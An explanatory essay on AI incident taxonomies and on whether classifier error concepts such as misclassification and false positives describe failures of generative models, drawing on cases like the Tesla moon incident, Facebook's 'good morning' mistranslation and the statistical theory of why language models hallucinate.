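# Classifier error categories and the failures of open-ended AI generation

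## Classifier errors and the incident taxonomies built around them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Researchers and journalists collect public reports of such events and code them, assigning each one categories from a taxonomy for what kind of harm occurred, who suffered it, and why the system failed. One collection, the AI Incident Database (AIID), opened to public searches in November 2020 (McGregor, 2021, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*). Sean McGregor directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the database. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, gives the database's size as 6,173 reports. A report is usually a news article, and a single incident may have twenty or more.

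Categorizing incidents by why the system failed lets a developer look up earlier systems of the same kind and check for the same weakness. This only works if the category identifies a failure mechanism, meaning the process that caused the failure, rather than the harm that followed.

Much of the vocabulary for failure mechanisms comes from work on classifiers. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". Engineers call it misclassification when the classifier assigns the wrong label, distributional shift when the data it receives in use differ from its training data, and a false positive when it reports a condition that is absent. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants instead do open-ended generation, which means they produce text, images or other output from a space too large to list, usually in response to a prompt. People who categorize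 incidents involving these systems often have only the classifier terms available, and it is not obvious which of those terms still describe a failure mechanism.

### The confusion matrix and its assumptions

An error model is the set of assumptions that determine what counts as an error and how to count errors. The standard tool for classifiers is the confusion matrix, a table that compares the correct labels with the labels the system gave. As a hypothetical example, suppose a camera system must detect yellow traffic lights, and engineers test it on 1,000 images, 100 of which show one.

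| | System reports a yellow light | System reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow light present | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| No yellow light | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) |

The system made 55 errors, a rate of 5.5%. It missed 10 of the 100 real lights (10%) and raised a false alarm on 45 of the 900 other images (5%). Of its 135 alarms, 90 (two-thirds) were right. Most classifiers compute a score and report the condition when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed lights, so engineers can trade one kind of error for the other.

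A classifier with ten labels needs a ten-by-ten table, and each cell off the diagonal is a different kind of misclassification, such as reporting a red light as yellow. Someone must then choose which label counts as the condition before an error can be called a false positive. Reporting a red light as yellow is a false positive for yellow and a false negative for red.

In symbols, the error rate is

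$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $f(x)$ the label the classifier gives, and $D$ the distribution from which inputs and labels come. The formula takes four things for granted:

- The labels form a fixed set, so a tester can find an error by checking whether two labels are equal.
- Each input has one correct label. Where an image is ambiguous, whoever prepared the test data has already picked one.
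- The output is repeatable. $f(x)$ is a function, so one run per image is enough.
- Training and test data come from one distribution, and so, if the test is to predict anything, do the data in use.

The assumption about distributions is the easiest to forget, and the matrix shows why it matters. If the same system runs on a motorway where 100 frames in 100,000 show a yellow light, and both of its error rates stay the same, it finds 90 real lights and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. This result comes from the changed mix of images, since the classifier handles each kind as well as before. A more severe distributional shift can bring in images unlike any in the training data, and then the error rates themselves change by an amount that the old test cannot predict.

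### The moon and the yellow light

This model fits a case from July 2021 well, when a Tesla owner posted a video of the car's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, displaying the moon as a yellow traffic light. The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 145*, with three reports. The display repeatedly showed yellow lights on a road that had none, according to Futurism's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light*.

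Tesla had chosen a small set of possible labels in advance, and nobody would dispute that the correct answer was "no traffic light". The system gave the same wrong answer throughout the video, which suggests that the error was repeatable, although the video can't prove it because successive frames differ slightly. An engineer could enter each frame in the lower left cell of the table above.

The misclassification is on video, but its cause is less certain. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* noted that the moon looked much yellower than usual that night, and a large yellow disc low over the road may well have been rare in the training images. If so, the error came from distributional shift. But that is a guess, because the published accounts don't describe the training images. Perhaps Tesla had plenty of moons in its data and the model still could not tell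 them from traffic lights.

The harm itself is partly unconfirmed. The AIID's editors wrote that the error "allegedly" made the car keep slowing down. SlashGear reported that someone asked the driver whether he could feel the car slowing, because the speed on the screen did not appear to change.

### What generation changes

Now take a chatbot and the prompt "write a short note declining a wedding invitation". Each of the four assumptions gives way.

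A language model has too many possible outputs for a confusion matrix. It builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens, and the matrix would need a row and a column for each.

Many of those sequences would make a good note. The valid set of a prompt, $V(x)$, contains every output that would be acceptable for it. Instead of checking whether two labels are equal, the tester now has to decide whether the output belongs to $V(x)$. Nobody can write that set down, so people have to judge the output, and their judgments differ. It is also hard to tell from a bad note what went wrong. A classifier's error can be described as mistaking a red light for a yellow one, but there is no equivalent description for a note that is rude or thanks the wrong couple.

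Chatbots also commonly work by sampling: they draw each output at random from the probabilities the model assigns. The same prompt can give a good note on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday with no change to the system. A prompt then has a per-prompt failure rate,

$$r(x)=\Pr_{o\,\sim\,p(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,o\notin V(x)\,]$$

where $o$ is one output and $p(\cdot\mid x)$ the model's distribution over outputs for that prompt. A single trial shows only that one draw passed or failed.

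A chatbot's task also depends on the user's prompt. Tesla's engineers decided which question their light detector would answer and could collect test images for it, but a chatbot's developer does not know whether the next user will want a sonnet, a diagnosis or a working program. The same sentence can be fine in a short story and a serious error in a summary of a court judgment. Tests therefore no longer have one agreed distribution $D$ of inputs and correct answers to draw on.

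A system can have some of these changes without the others, which matters for judging the older taxonomies.

### CSET's three kinds of failure

The AIID's first taxonomy grew out of work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The CSET policy brief *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) divides unexpected failures into three kinds. In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

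None of these definitions mentions a label, and a chatbot can receive an unexpected input, pursue the wrong aim or escape supervision as easily as a light detector can. The illustrations, however, do involve classifiers. Arnold and Toner placed distributional shift under robustness, which they explained with six invented scenarios. In five of them, the system misclassifies an input among a few possible conditions: a phone app misses skin cancers on dark skin; a driverless taxi brakes for a face printed on a bus; a missile-defence system mistakes glare for a launch; a chemical plant's controller classifies conditions as safe using data from storm-damaged sensors; and a targeting system mistakes painted school buses for enemy vehicles. The sixth system forecasts electricity prices from false data, and none of the six writes anything.

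The specification category applies better to open-ended generation. Arnold and Toner's examples of instructions that designers give to machine learning systems include picking out photos of cats and predicting the next word of a sentence. These tasks are similar because a language model in training acts as a classifier, with a fixed vocabulary and one recorded next word at each position. The classifier's error model describes that training step quite exactly, but it does not describe the finished answer, which is what users read and incident reports cover. The gap between predicting the next word well and giving a good answer is a specification problem in Arnold and Toner's sense, since no simple rule captures everything people want from an answer.

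Their cat example shows that this is tricky even for a classifier. They offer the rule "minimize the number of photos incorrectly labeled as 'cat'". Read literally, the rule counts only false positives, so a system that never labels a photo "cat" satisfies it perfectly while missing every cat.

McGregor announced the AIID's first complete taxonomy on 8 July 2021, the same month as the brief. The French version of his post, the AI Incident Database's *La première taxonomie des incidents d'IA*, names Arnold and Toner among the taxonomy's makers and credits a rotating group of Georgetown students with the coding. The three kinds of failure became a field called "Causative factors within AI system". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 45 incidents for specification, 35 for robustness, 16 for assurance and 22 for unknown or unclear. These add to 118, while other fields on the page,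 such as the one for deaths, add to 100, so some incidents evidently have more than one cause. The students could not settle on a cause for about a fifth of the incidents.

The "Relevant AI functions" field reflects the older picture more than the causes do. Its options are perception (sensing the environment), cognition (making decisions) and action (carrying decisions out). The levels of autonomy likewise depend on who makes or executes a decision. This scheme works well for a car or a security robot. But if a chatbot wrote something false, a coder would have to classify the writing as a decision or an action, and two careful coders could easily choose differently.

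### Raji and colleagues on products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) started from a different point and produced a taxonomy that draws much less on classifier errors. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, they argued that debates on AI ethics too often assume that deployed systems work. They began with more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository, a spreadsheet, separate from the AIID, that journalism professionals help to fill. They kept 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from its failure. They tagged these cases, met and merged tags, then tagged the cases again.

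The resulting taxonomy sorts failures into four groups. The first is impossible tasks, which may be conceptually impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face, or practically impossible, such as predicting crime without accurate data on where it happens. Engineering failures cover flaws in design or implementation and missing safety features. Post-deployment failures cover poor robustness, adversarial attacks and unanticipated interactions. Communication failures cover false or overstated claims about what a system can do, and selling a system for a purpose it cannot reliably serve.

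In this scheme, false positives are evidence of bad design. The main example is English-language testing in Britain, where ETS, the testing company, used voice recognition to find people who had sent a stand-in to their exam. ETS labelled 58% of 58,459 tests "invalid" and another 39% "questionable", and the Home Office began to cancel visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Each candidate either had or had not used a stand-in, so every wrong accusation was strictly a false positive. Raji and colleagues nevertheless filed the case under design failures, rather than making "false positive" a category, because they were interested in the apparent choice to prioritize catching cheats over protecting the innocent. They acknowledged that they could not be sure anyone had tuned the model that way.

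Language systems also appear in scattered places, including two cases whose placement doesn't depend on a fixed label set. One, listed under robustness, is a language model in Google's search engine that failed to handle negation, so a query about what to do during a seizure returned advice on what *not* to do. The other is Microsoft's 2018 claim that its Chinese-to-English translation equalled human work, which is listed under overstated capabilities because later researchers found that the claim failed for whole documents.

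The difficulty here lies instead in defining what it means for a system to "work." Raji and colleagues considered three definitions of functionality and found a problem with each: fitness for the intended use (some intended uses are impossible), living up to the vendor's claims (the vendor may have specified the wrong thing), and meeting stakeholders' expectations (too broad). All three are easier to apply to a product with one job. An exam-fraud detector's intended use can be stated in advance, but much of a general chatbot's intended use depends on the prompt.

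### Goals, methods and failure causes

The GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) taxonomy comes closest to recording technical mechanisms. Pittaras and McGregor presented it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* at a workshop in February 2023. They use "open source" to mean that the evidence is public. This evidence is mostly news reports, whose writers seldom know how the system worked.

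GMF labels each incident with a goal, a method and a failure cause. The goal is what the system was for, such as face recognition or translation. The method is how its makers built it, such as a transformer (the neural-network design behind most current language models). The failure cause is the technical reason it failed, such as "Concept Drift" or "Distributional Bias". Reports usually state the goal and omit the failure cause, so annotators start with the goal. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and use those cases and expert knowledge to infer likely methods. They then repeat the step to infer likely causes.

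Because so much of this is inference, each GMF label is marked "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does. In the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 48.68% of the labels were known and 51.32% potential. These incidents had on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. Since an incident typically has several causes, the incident counts for different causes overlap and can't be read as shares of a total.

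The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, as it stood in 2026, gives these leading counts for failure causes:

| Known | Incidents | Potential | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
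| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

All five leading potential causes concern the training data or how well the model learned from it. When annotators had to guess, they mostly chose the textbook explanation of why a trained model fails. When they were nearly certain, they also chose other kinds of causes, such as "Unsafe Exposure or Access". This is limited evidence because it covers only the top five causes in each list, but it fits the idea that annotators rely on the older error model mainly when evidence is thin.

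"Misinformation Generation Hazard" seems designed for generative systems. Judging by its name, it differs from its neighbouring entries because it describes an actual or possible output. "Generalization Failure", for example, describes a relation between what a model learned and what it later encountered. The name "Misinformation Generation Hazard" does not specify how the system came to produce the output, or even whether it composed a falsehood or merely spread one.

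GMF could add such a label without a redesign because Pittaras and McGregor chose open tagging. They did not fix the lists of goals, methods or causes in advance, so an annotator who found no suitable entry could create one. They also postponed any hierarchy. Because the lists were flat, they were quick to extend, and mechanisms, properties of data and kinds of output could all be listed as "causes".

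### Incident 72 and the label "classifier-era"

The label "classifier-era" would separate these taxonomies from later ones built from generative incidents alone, such as the taxonomy from 499 reported cases in slides on the USENIX website, but it only partly fits GMF. It describes most of the cases there. The most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24), and the most common known technology is visual object detection (74). But chatbots are third among the goals, with 18 incidents, and Pittaras and McGregor demonstrated their whole method on AIID incident 72, which involved a translator, a system that generates text.

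The outline of incident 72 is well established. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit, with an Arabic greeting. Israeli police arrested him, and a police spokeswoman confirmed an arrest "on suspicion of incitement" and said he was quickly released, as Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. The newspaper Haaretz reported that the officers had relied on Facebook's automatic translation and that no Arabic speaker had read the post. Police would neither confirm nor deny this account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* records that Facebook apologised for the translation error, so the mistranslation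 is not in serious doubt.

Accounts differ on the details. The AI Incident Database's *Palestinian Facebook users* page dates the incident to 17 October, Magid dates it to the 15th, the date of the photo, and Privacy International says the arrest happened on the same day as the post. Haaretz gave the translation as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The Jewish Press (2017) has "hurt them" in both languages, and the AIID's summary gives the Hebrew as "hurt them" although its headline says "attack them". A reader's comment on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, probably explains the different wordings. The Hebrew verb in the screenshot can mean to strike, harm or insult, and a related noun is the everyday word for a terrorist attack. Journalists seem to have translated the same Hebrew word into English in two ways.

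That confusion illustrates the valid set fairly well, since even the wrong translation has several acceptable translations. The Arabic original, a colloquial form that means roughly "may He give them a good morning", also has several good translations, and Facebook's engineers could not have listed them all for every post. Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* gives the company's own figure of about 4.5 billion translated posts a day.

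Nobody outside Facebook has established the mechanism. Magid noted that a single letter separates the colloquial greeting from "hurt them". Readers of Language Log proposed at least three explanations: confusion with the verb "to slaughter", confusion with another verb that can mean "to hurt", and a rare dictionary sense of the greeting's own verb, "to attack by morning". Some suspected that the form was too colloquial to appear in the system's training texts. One commenter wrote that translation engines "hallucinate" by swapping or dropping letters, five years before that word came to be used for chatbots. GMF labels the case "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data". The published example shows that these labels came from a press passage on the difficulty of Arabic dialects, two earlier translation incidents (one at Google, one at a Chinese app), and experts' general knowledge of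 languages with little training data. "Limited Training Data" is a sensible inference, but it is based on similar cases and not on an examination of the system.

Set beside the moon and a present-day chatbot, the translator falls in between.

| | Moon as yellow light (incident 145) | Translated post (incident 72) | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | A short list of labels | Any Hebrew or English text | Any text |
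| Acceptable outputs | One | Several | Often very many |
| Same input again | Same label, as far as the video shows | Probably the same translation | May differ each time |
| Who sets the task | Tesla | Facebook | The user, through the prompt |

Translation services usually return the highest-scoring translation rather than picking one at random, so running the post from incident 72 through again would probably have produced the same result. No account of the incident mentions anyone trying this.

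Pittaras and McGregor therefore built GMF from material that already included an unbounded output space and multiple acceptable answers. Their worked example lacks sampling and a task set by the user. "Fixed-task" would describe the older taxonomies more accurately than "classifier-era", though even that fits the 18 chatbot incidents poorly. A category that covers mistranslations can probably also cover a false sentence from a chatbot, at least as far as the form of the output goes. Trouble seems more likely with categories that assume a known task or a reproducible failure, because they have been tested much less on cases where those assumptions don't hold.

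In incident 72, the police acted as a kind of classifier. They had to sort a post into "threat" or "no threat" and wrongly chose "threat", so the arrest was a false positive. The mistranslation that led to the arrest was an error in generated text, which does not fit any cell of the confusion matrix.

Coders have not classified bad sentences consistently since. The AI Incident Database also applies a taxonomy from MIT, with labels that a machine assigned in at least the moon case. That case is filed under "Lack of capability or robustness", as is a 2020 case in which Facebook translated Xi Jinping's name from Burmese into English as an obscenity. Another Facebook translation error, this time in Thai, is filed under ["False or misleading information"](#), although the company's translation tool failed in much the same way both times. The first label describes a weakness in the system, while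 the second describes a defect in the information it gave people.

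## Whether a false statement is a misclassification

A coder could settle the mismatch between Facebook's two translation errors by filing both under the old classifier term, misclassification. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best argument for doing so in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces, usually with no sign of doubt. They argued, with a supporting proof, that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification", which is classification with only two labels.

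Kalai and colleagues open with a question about the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for the day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Because the answer must be a day and month, there are only a few hundred possible answers, one of them correct, so the question already resembles a classifier's task. Kalai and colleagues meant the proof to cover much more, including biographies and other long texts whose possible versions nobody could list.

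### Turning a language model into a classifier

The argument is a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. Here, it shows that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. If recognition is impossible for some kind of statement, a model that generates such statements will get many of them wrong. The proof concerns base models, which have been through pretraining, where they learn to imitate a large body of text, but not post-training, where developers turn them into assistants.

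The reduction has four steps:

1. Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. For hallucinations, $E$ contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood in it. The training distribution $p$ gives the probability of each text in the source of the training data, and it contains no errors.
2. Set an "Is it valid?" test. Half of the items are valid texts, which the tester draws with the probabilities in $p$. The other half are errors, each as likely as any other. A classifier has to label every item "valid" or "error".
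3. Build a classifier from the language model, which assigns each text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. Label the text "valid" if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise.
4. Compare two rates: err, the probability that a text generated by the model is an error, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), the share of test items that the derived classifier mislabels.

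The threshold, $1/|E|$, is the probability each error would have if a model produced only errors, all equally often. Nobody needs to train or run the derived classifier, because it only compares probabilities the model already has with this threshold.

Error-free training data make it easier for a model to avoid errors, and under these conditions some models never err. For example, a model could answer "I don't know" to everything or copy out its training texts. The proof therefore has to show how ordinary pretraining rules out such models.

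### The bound and why it holds

The result is an inequality:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones.

The last term is $\delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of texts that the derived classifier labels "valid". It is the gap between how often the model generates a text from $A$ and how often such a text occurs in the training distribution. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance.

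Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because it rewards a model for giving high probability to the training texts. If the model gave the texts in $A$ too little probability overall, multiplying all their probabilities by the same constant and shrinking the others to compensate would reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues showed that $\delta$ is exactly the steepness of the loss in the direction of this rescaling. A model with a large $\delta$, such as the model that always answers "I don't know", could therefore be improved easily by rescaling its probabilities.

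An invented example makes the proof easier to follow. Suppose there are 1,000 valid texts and 200,000 errors, so $|V|/|E|$ is 0.005 and the threshold is 0.000005. The derived classifier recognizes every error, but it also rejects some valid texts, which together make up 40% of the training distribution. Since valid texts fill half the test, the results are:

| Share of test items | Labelled "valid" | Labelled "error" |
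|---|---|---|
| Valid texts | 30% | 20% |
| Errors | 0% | 50% |

So err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.2. If $\delta$ is 0.02, the bound is 2 × 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.02 = 0.375, which means at least 37.5% of what the model generates is false.

The proof works by tracking where the probability can go. The training distribution puts 40% of its probability on texts below the threshold, so a model with a $\delta$ of 0.02 puts at least 38% there. Valid texts can absorb very little of it. There are only 1,000 of them, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 0.000005, which makes 0.005 in total. The remaining 37.5% has to fall on errors. In symbols, with $B$ for the texts at or below the threshold,

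$$\hat p(B\cap E)=\hat p(B)-\hat p(B\cap V)\;\ge\;p(B)-\delta-\frac{|V|}{|E|}$$

and $p(B)$ is twice what the rejected valid texts contribute to err$_{\text{iiv}}$.

In the example, the classifier never labelled an error "valid". When it does, each such error adds $1/(2|E|)$ to err$_{\text{iiv}}$. The error's probability is above the threshold, so it adds more than $1/|E|$ to err, again at least twice as much. Adding the two parts gives the full inequality. The proof does not depend on neural networks or on predicting one word at a time.

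### Facts that appear only once

Using the bound requires a value for err$_{\text{iiv}}$. The best-known result supplies one for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and can't be inferred from other facts. It goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024, first circulated in 2023). Kalai and Vempala considered a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich for lunch, where, when and why. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model composes whole sentences of this kind from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, however good it is at prediction.

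The result relies on a statistical estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a training set mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each. The singleton rate, meaning the share of mentions whose fact appears exactly once, is two in ten, or 20%. If someone removes one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't contain that birthday. By the same reasoning, the next mention from the same source has about a 20% chance of being a birthday that the training set lacks. Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but with millions the estimate becomes quite accurate.

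A model cannot learn a person's birthday if its training data never contained it. A calibrated base model imitates the source of that data, so it still gives dates for such people about as often as the source does, and almost all of those dates are wrong. This leads to the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

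Kalai and Vempala proved this for a model that writes without a prompt and never abstains. Kalai and colleagues added prompts and "I don't know" answers, and derived the result from the general bound. In their version, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training examples, and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$. The corrections matter more than the rule of thumb suggests. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, they take away about two percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of 18% if $\delta$ is zero. With one million examples the guarantee falls below 8%.

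The central step of the proof is to treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, since training revealed nothing about them. The derived classifier's labels then can't depend on these dates, so the classifier does no better on average than a coin flip on the part of the test that concerns the people whose birthdays are missing. This makes err$_{\text{iiv}}$ at least about half the probability of meeting a missing fact. The general bound multiplies err$_{\text{iiv}}$ by 2, which gives about the full probability.

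Kalai and colleagues also described a calibrated model whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate from the same assumptions. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations by varying how much of the training set was new. Hallucination changed as the theory predicts, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026).

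The result explains less about some of the best-known failures, such as language models citing articles and court cases that do not exist. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting invented cases. But they point out that real publications usually appear many times in the training data, in reference lists, indexes and CVs. Few of them are singletons, so there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause these errors. The cause may be something else, such as a model too small to store so many titles.

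They also saw no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors when it works from a supplied text, as in summarizing or translating, because a check against the source could filter out the mistakes. This is more convincing for summaries than for the "good morning" post of incident 72, because checking that translation would have required knowledge of colloquial Arabic that Facebook's system apparently lacked.

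### Which texts the classifier mislabels

The bound connects two rates. As the birthday example shows, it does not imply that the model mistook any given false statement for a true one.

If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the derived classifier labels every date an error. That label is wrong for the true birthday and right for the other 364 dates. When the model generates a date, the user will therefore almost certainly read a false statement that the classifier labelled correctly.

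The bound is nearly exact here. The classifier mislabels all the valid items and none of the errors, so err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2 and $\delta$ is zero. Leaving abstentions aside, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, barely below the actual rate of 364/365. Misclassification therefore accounts for the rate, but the mislabelled item is the true answer, which the model failed to single out. In the case of the moon and the yellow light, by contrast, the wrong label was itself the output on the driver's screen.

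The inequality also works in only one direction. In the example with 1,000 valid texts and 200,000 errors, a model might give half its probability to one popular falsehood and spread the other half evenly over the valid texts. Each valid text then has a probability of 0.0005, well above the threshold. The derived classifier mislabels only the falsehood, one text out of 201,000, so err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.0000025 and $\delta$ is zero. Half of what the model writes is still false. Clean training data should not produce such a model, but data that repeat one misconception thousands of times might. Someone investigating an incident starts from a false output and looks for its cause, so they cannot use the inequality to infer a high misclassification rate.

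Another problem is that incident reports concern finished products, and post-training can make $\delta$ large, whereas the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is small. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) wrote that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". If post-training raised $\delta$ from 0.02 to 0.4 in the example with a 37.5% error rate, the bound would fall below zero and be uninformative.

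Kalai and colleagues gave another explanation for the falsehoods that survive post-training. They argued that most tests score "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so developers who optimize for those tests encourage guessing. This explanation concerns incentives and does not depend on the reduction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. But abstaining can also mean withholding valid answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting a calibrated model's error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers.

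Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being badly calibrated. Working in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they found that the crucial property is "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, rather than calibration. A model must innovate to hallucinate, and any model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. Copying the training data and always abstaining are safe because neither produces a new statement, but miscalibration does not protect a model that still produces them.

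Das and Srivastava's result strengthens the statistical case. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds gives no information once the training set is large enough, which left open the possibility that more data alone would cure the problem. Das and Srivastava ruled that out for models that innovate. But their measure compares a model's output with its training data and needs no classifier. If the statistical root of hallucination can be described without classification, then "misclassification" is one of several ways to describe it.

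### A valid set that someone else supplies

The reduction first splits plausible texts into valid ones and errors, but the proof does not specify how to make this split. In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues wrote that they "side-step these definitional tangles" by analysing an abstract set of errors. They compared this with the theory of telling dogs from cats, which can be developed without deciding how to label a picture of both.

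This is fair for a lower bound, since the inequality holds for any split, but an incident coder has to choose one. Kalai and colleagues listed several cases that their framework handles poorly. A biography with one wrong date and a biography with twenty count equally as errors. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is wrong, but nothing in the prompt or the response shows why.

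In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the distinction between facts and hallucinations is clear-cut but odd. As Das and Srivastava explain, a fact is anything the source of the training data could contain, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia is a fact, and a statement absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination even if it is true. A journalist reporting an incident would not call a true statement a hallucination.

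Open-ended prompts cause a more technical difficulty. With prompts, the bound replaces $|V|/|E|$ with the size of the largest valid set for any prompt divided by the size of the smallest error set for any prompt. A chatbot's users ask for wedding notes, which have an enormous number of acceptable versions, and ask true-or-false questions, which have one wrong answer. If one calculation covers both, the ratio is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

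Applying the bound to one kind of prompt at a time fixes this. It works well for birthdays, but for wedding notes it is far from clear that plausible but unacceptable versions outnumber acceptable ones by enough to make the ratio small. So the bound is most useful where generation most resembles classification, with a short answer that has one correct value and many wrong ones.

The error rate also counts only bad outputs and ignores good ones that the model never produces. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied the conflict between avoiding invalid output and covering the full range of valid output. They gave the example of a model that outputs only "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but is useless. The table for the yellow-light detector recorded both false alarms and missed lights, but err has no equivalent of a missed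 light.

### Whether a shared cause justifies a shared category

None of this makes the reduction a weak result. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of the four authors, said that pretrained models must hallucinate on content they cannot classify as valid or invalid. Others have also adopted the vocabulary of classification. Hintsanen (2026) titled a paper on making models abstain *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*.

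The strongest reason to keep the category is practical. Researchers have studied the causes of misclassification for decades, and the reduction lets them apply that knowledge to generated text. Besides missing facts, Kalai and colleagues discuss several other causes:

- *A poor model.* Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models read tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, and do not see single letters. A later model from the same company, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out first and counted correctly.
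- *Unusual prompts.* A question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare enough in the training data to mislead some models, which is an instance of distributional shift.
- *Errors in the training data*, such as conspiracy theories that a model repeats.
- *Problems too hard to compute*, such as deciphering a well-encrypted message.

A language model's design can cause errors even when the model isn't missing a fact. A trigram model, an older design, predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words with "He", it uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. No amount of extra data would help, because the prediction doesn't depend on the first word of the prompt.

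These causes call for different repairs. A developer could connect a fact database to fix missing birthdays, let the model spell words out to fix letter counting, and correct the training data to remove a conspiracy theory. If a coder labels them all "misclassification", a developer who reads that label learns little more than that the output was wrong. Kalai and Vempala noted that people already tend to separate such cases, often calling mistakes about rule-based facts, such as sums, "reasoning errors" or "arithmetic errors" rather than "hallucinations".

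Calling an error a misclassification never explained why the classifier failed either, as the moon incident showed. But it did involve two labels, the right one and the wrong one, and an engineer who reads "moon reported as yellow light" knows which pictures to collect. The "Is it valid?" test has only the labels "valid" and "error", so an invented birthday, a miscounted letter and a mistranslated greeting all get the same label. The reduction still calls these misclassifications, but without the detail that made the term useful to engineers.

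Published replies to the statistical account mostly concern what it leaves out. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that abstention and better calibration would help, but objects that calibration alone does not address errors from an incorrect internal world model. A model given the right documents may still misread them or fail to resolve a conflict between them. Kalai and colleagues could answer that these errors belong under "poor model". That is probably correct, but it broadens the category and makes it even less informative for a coder.

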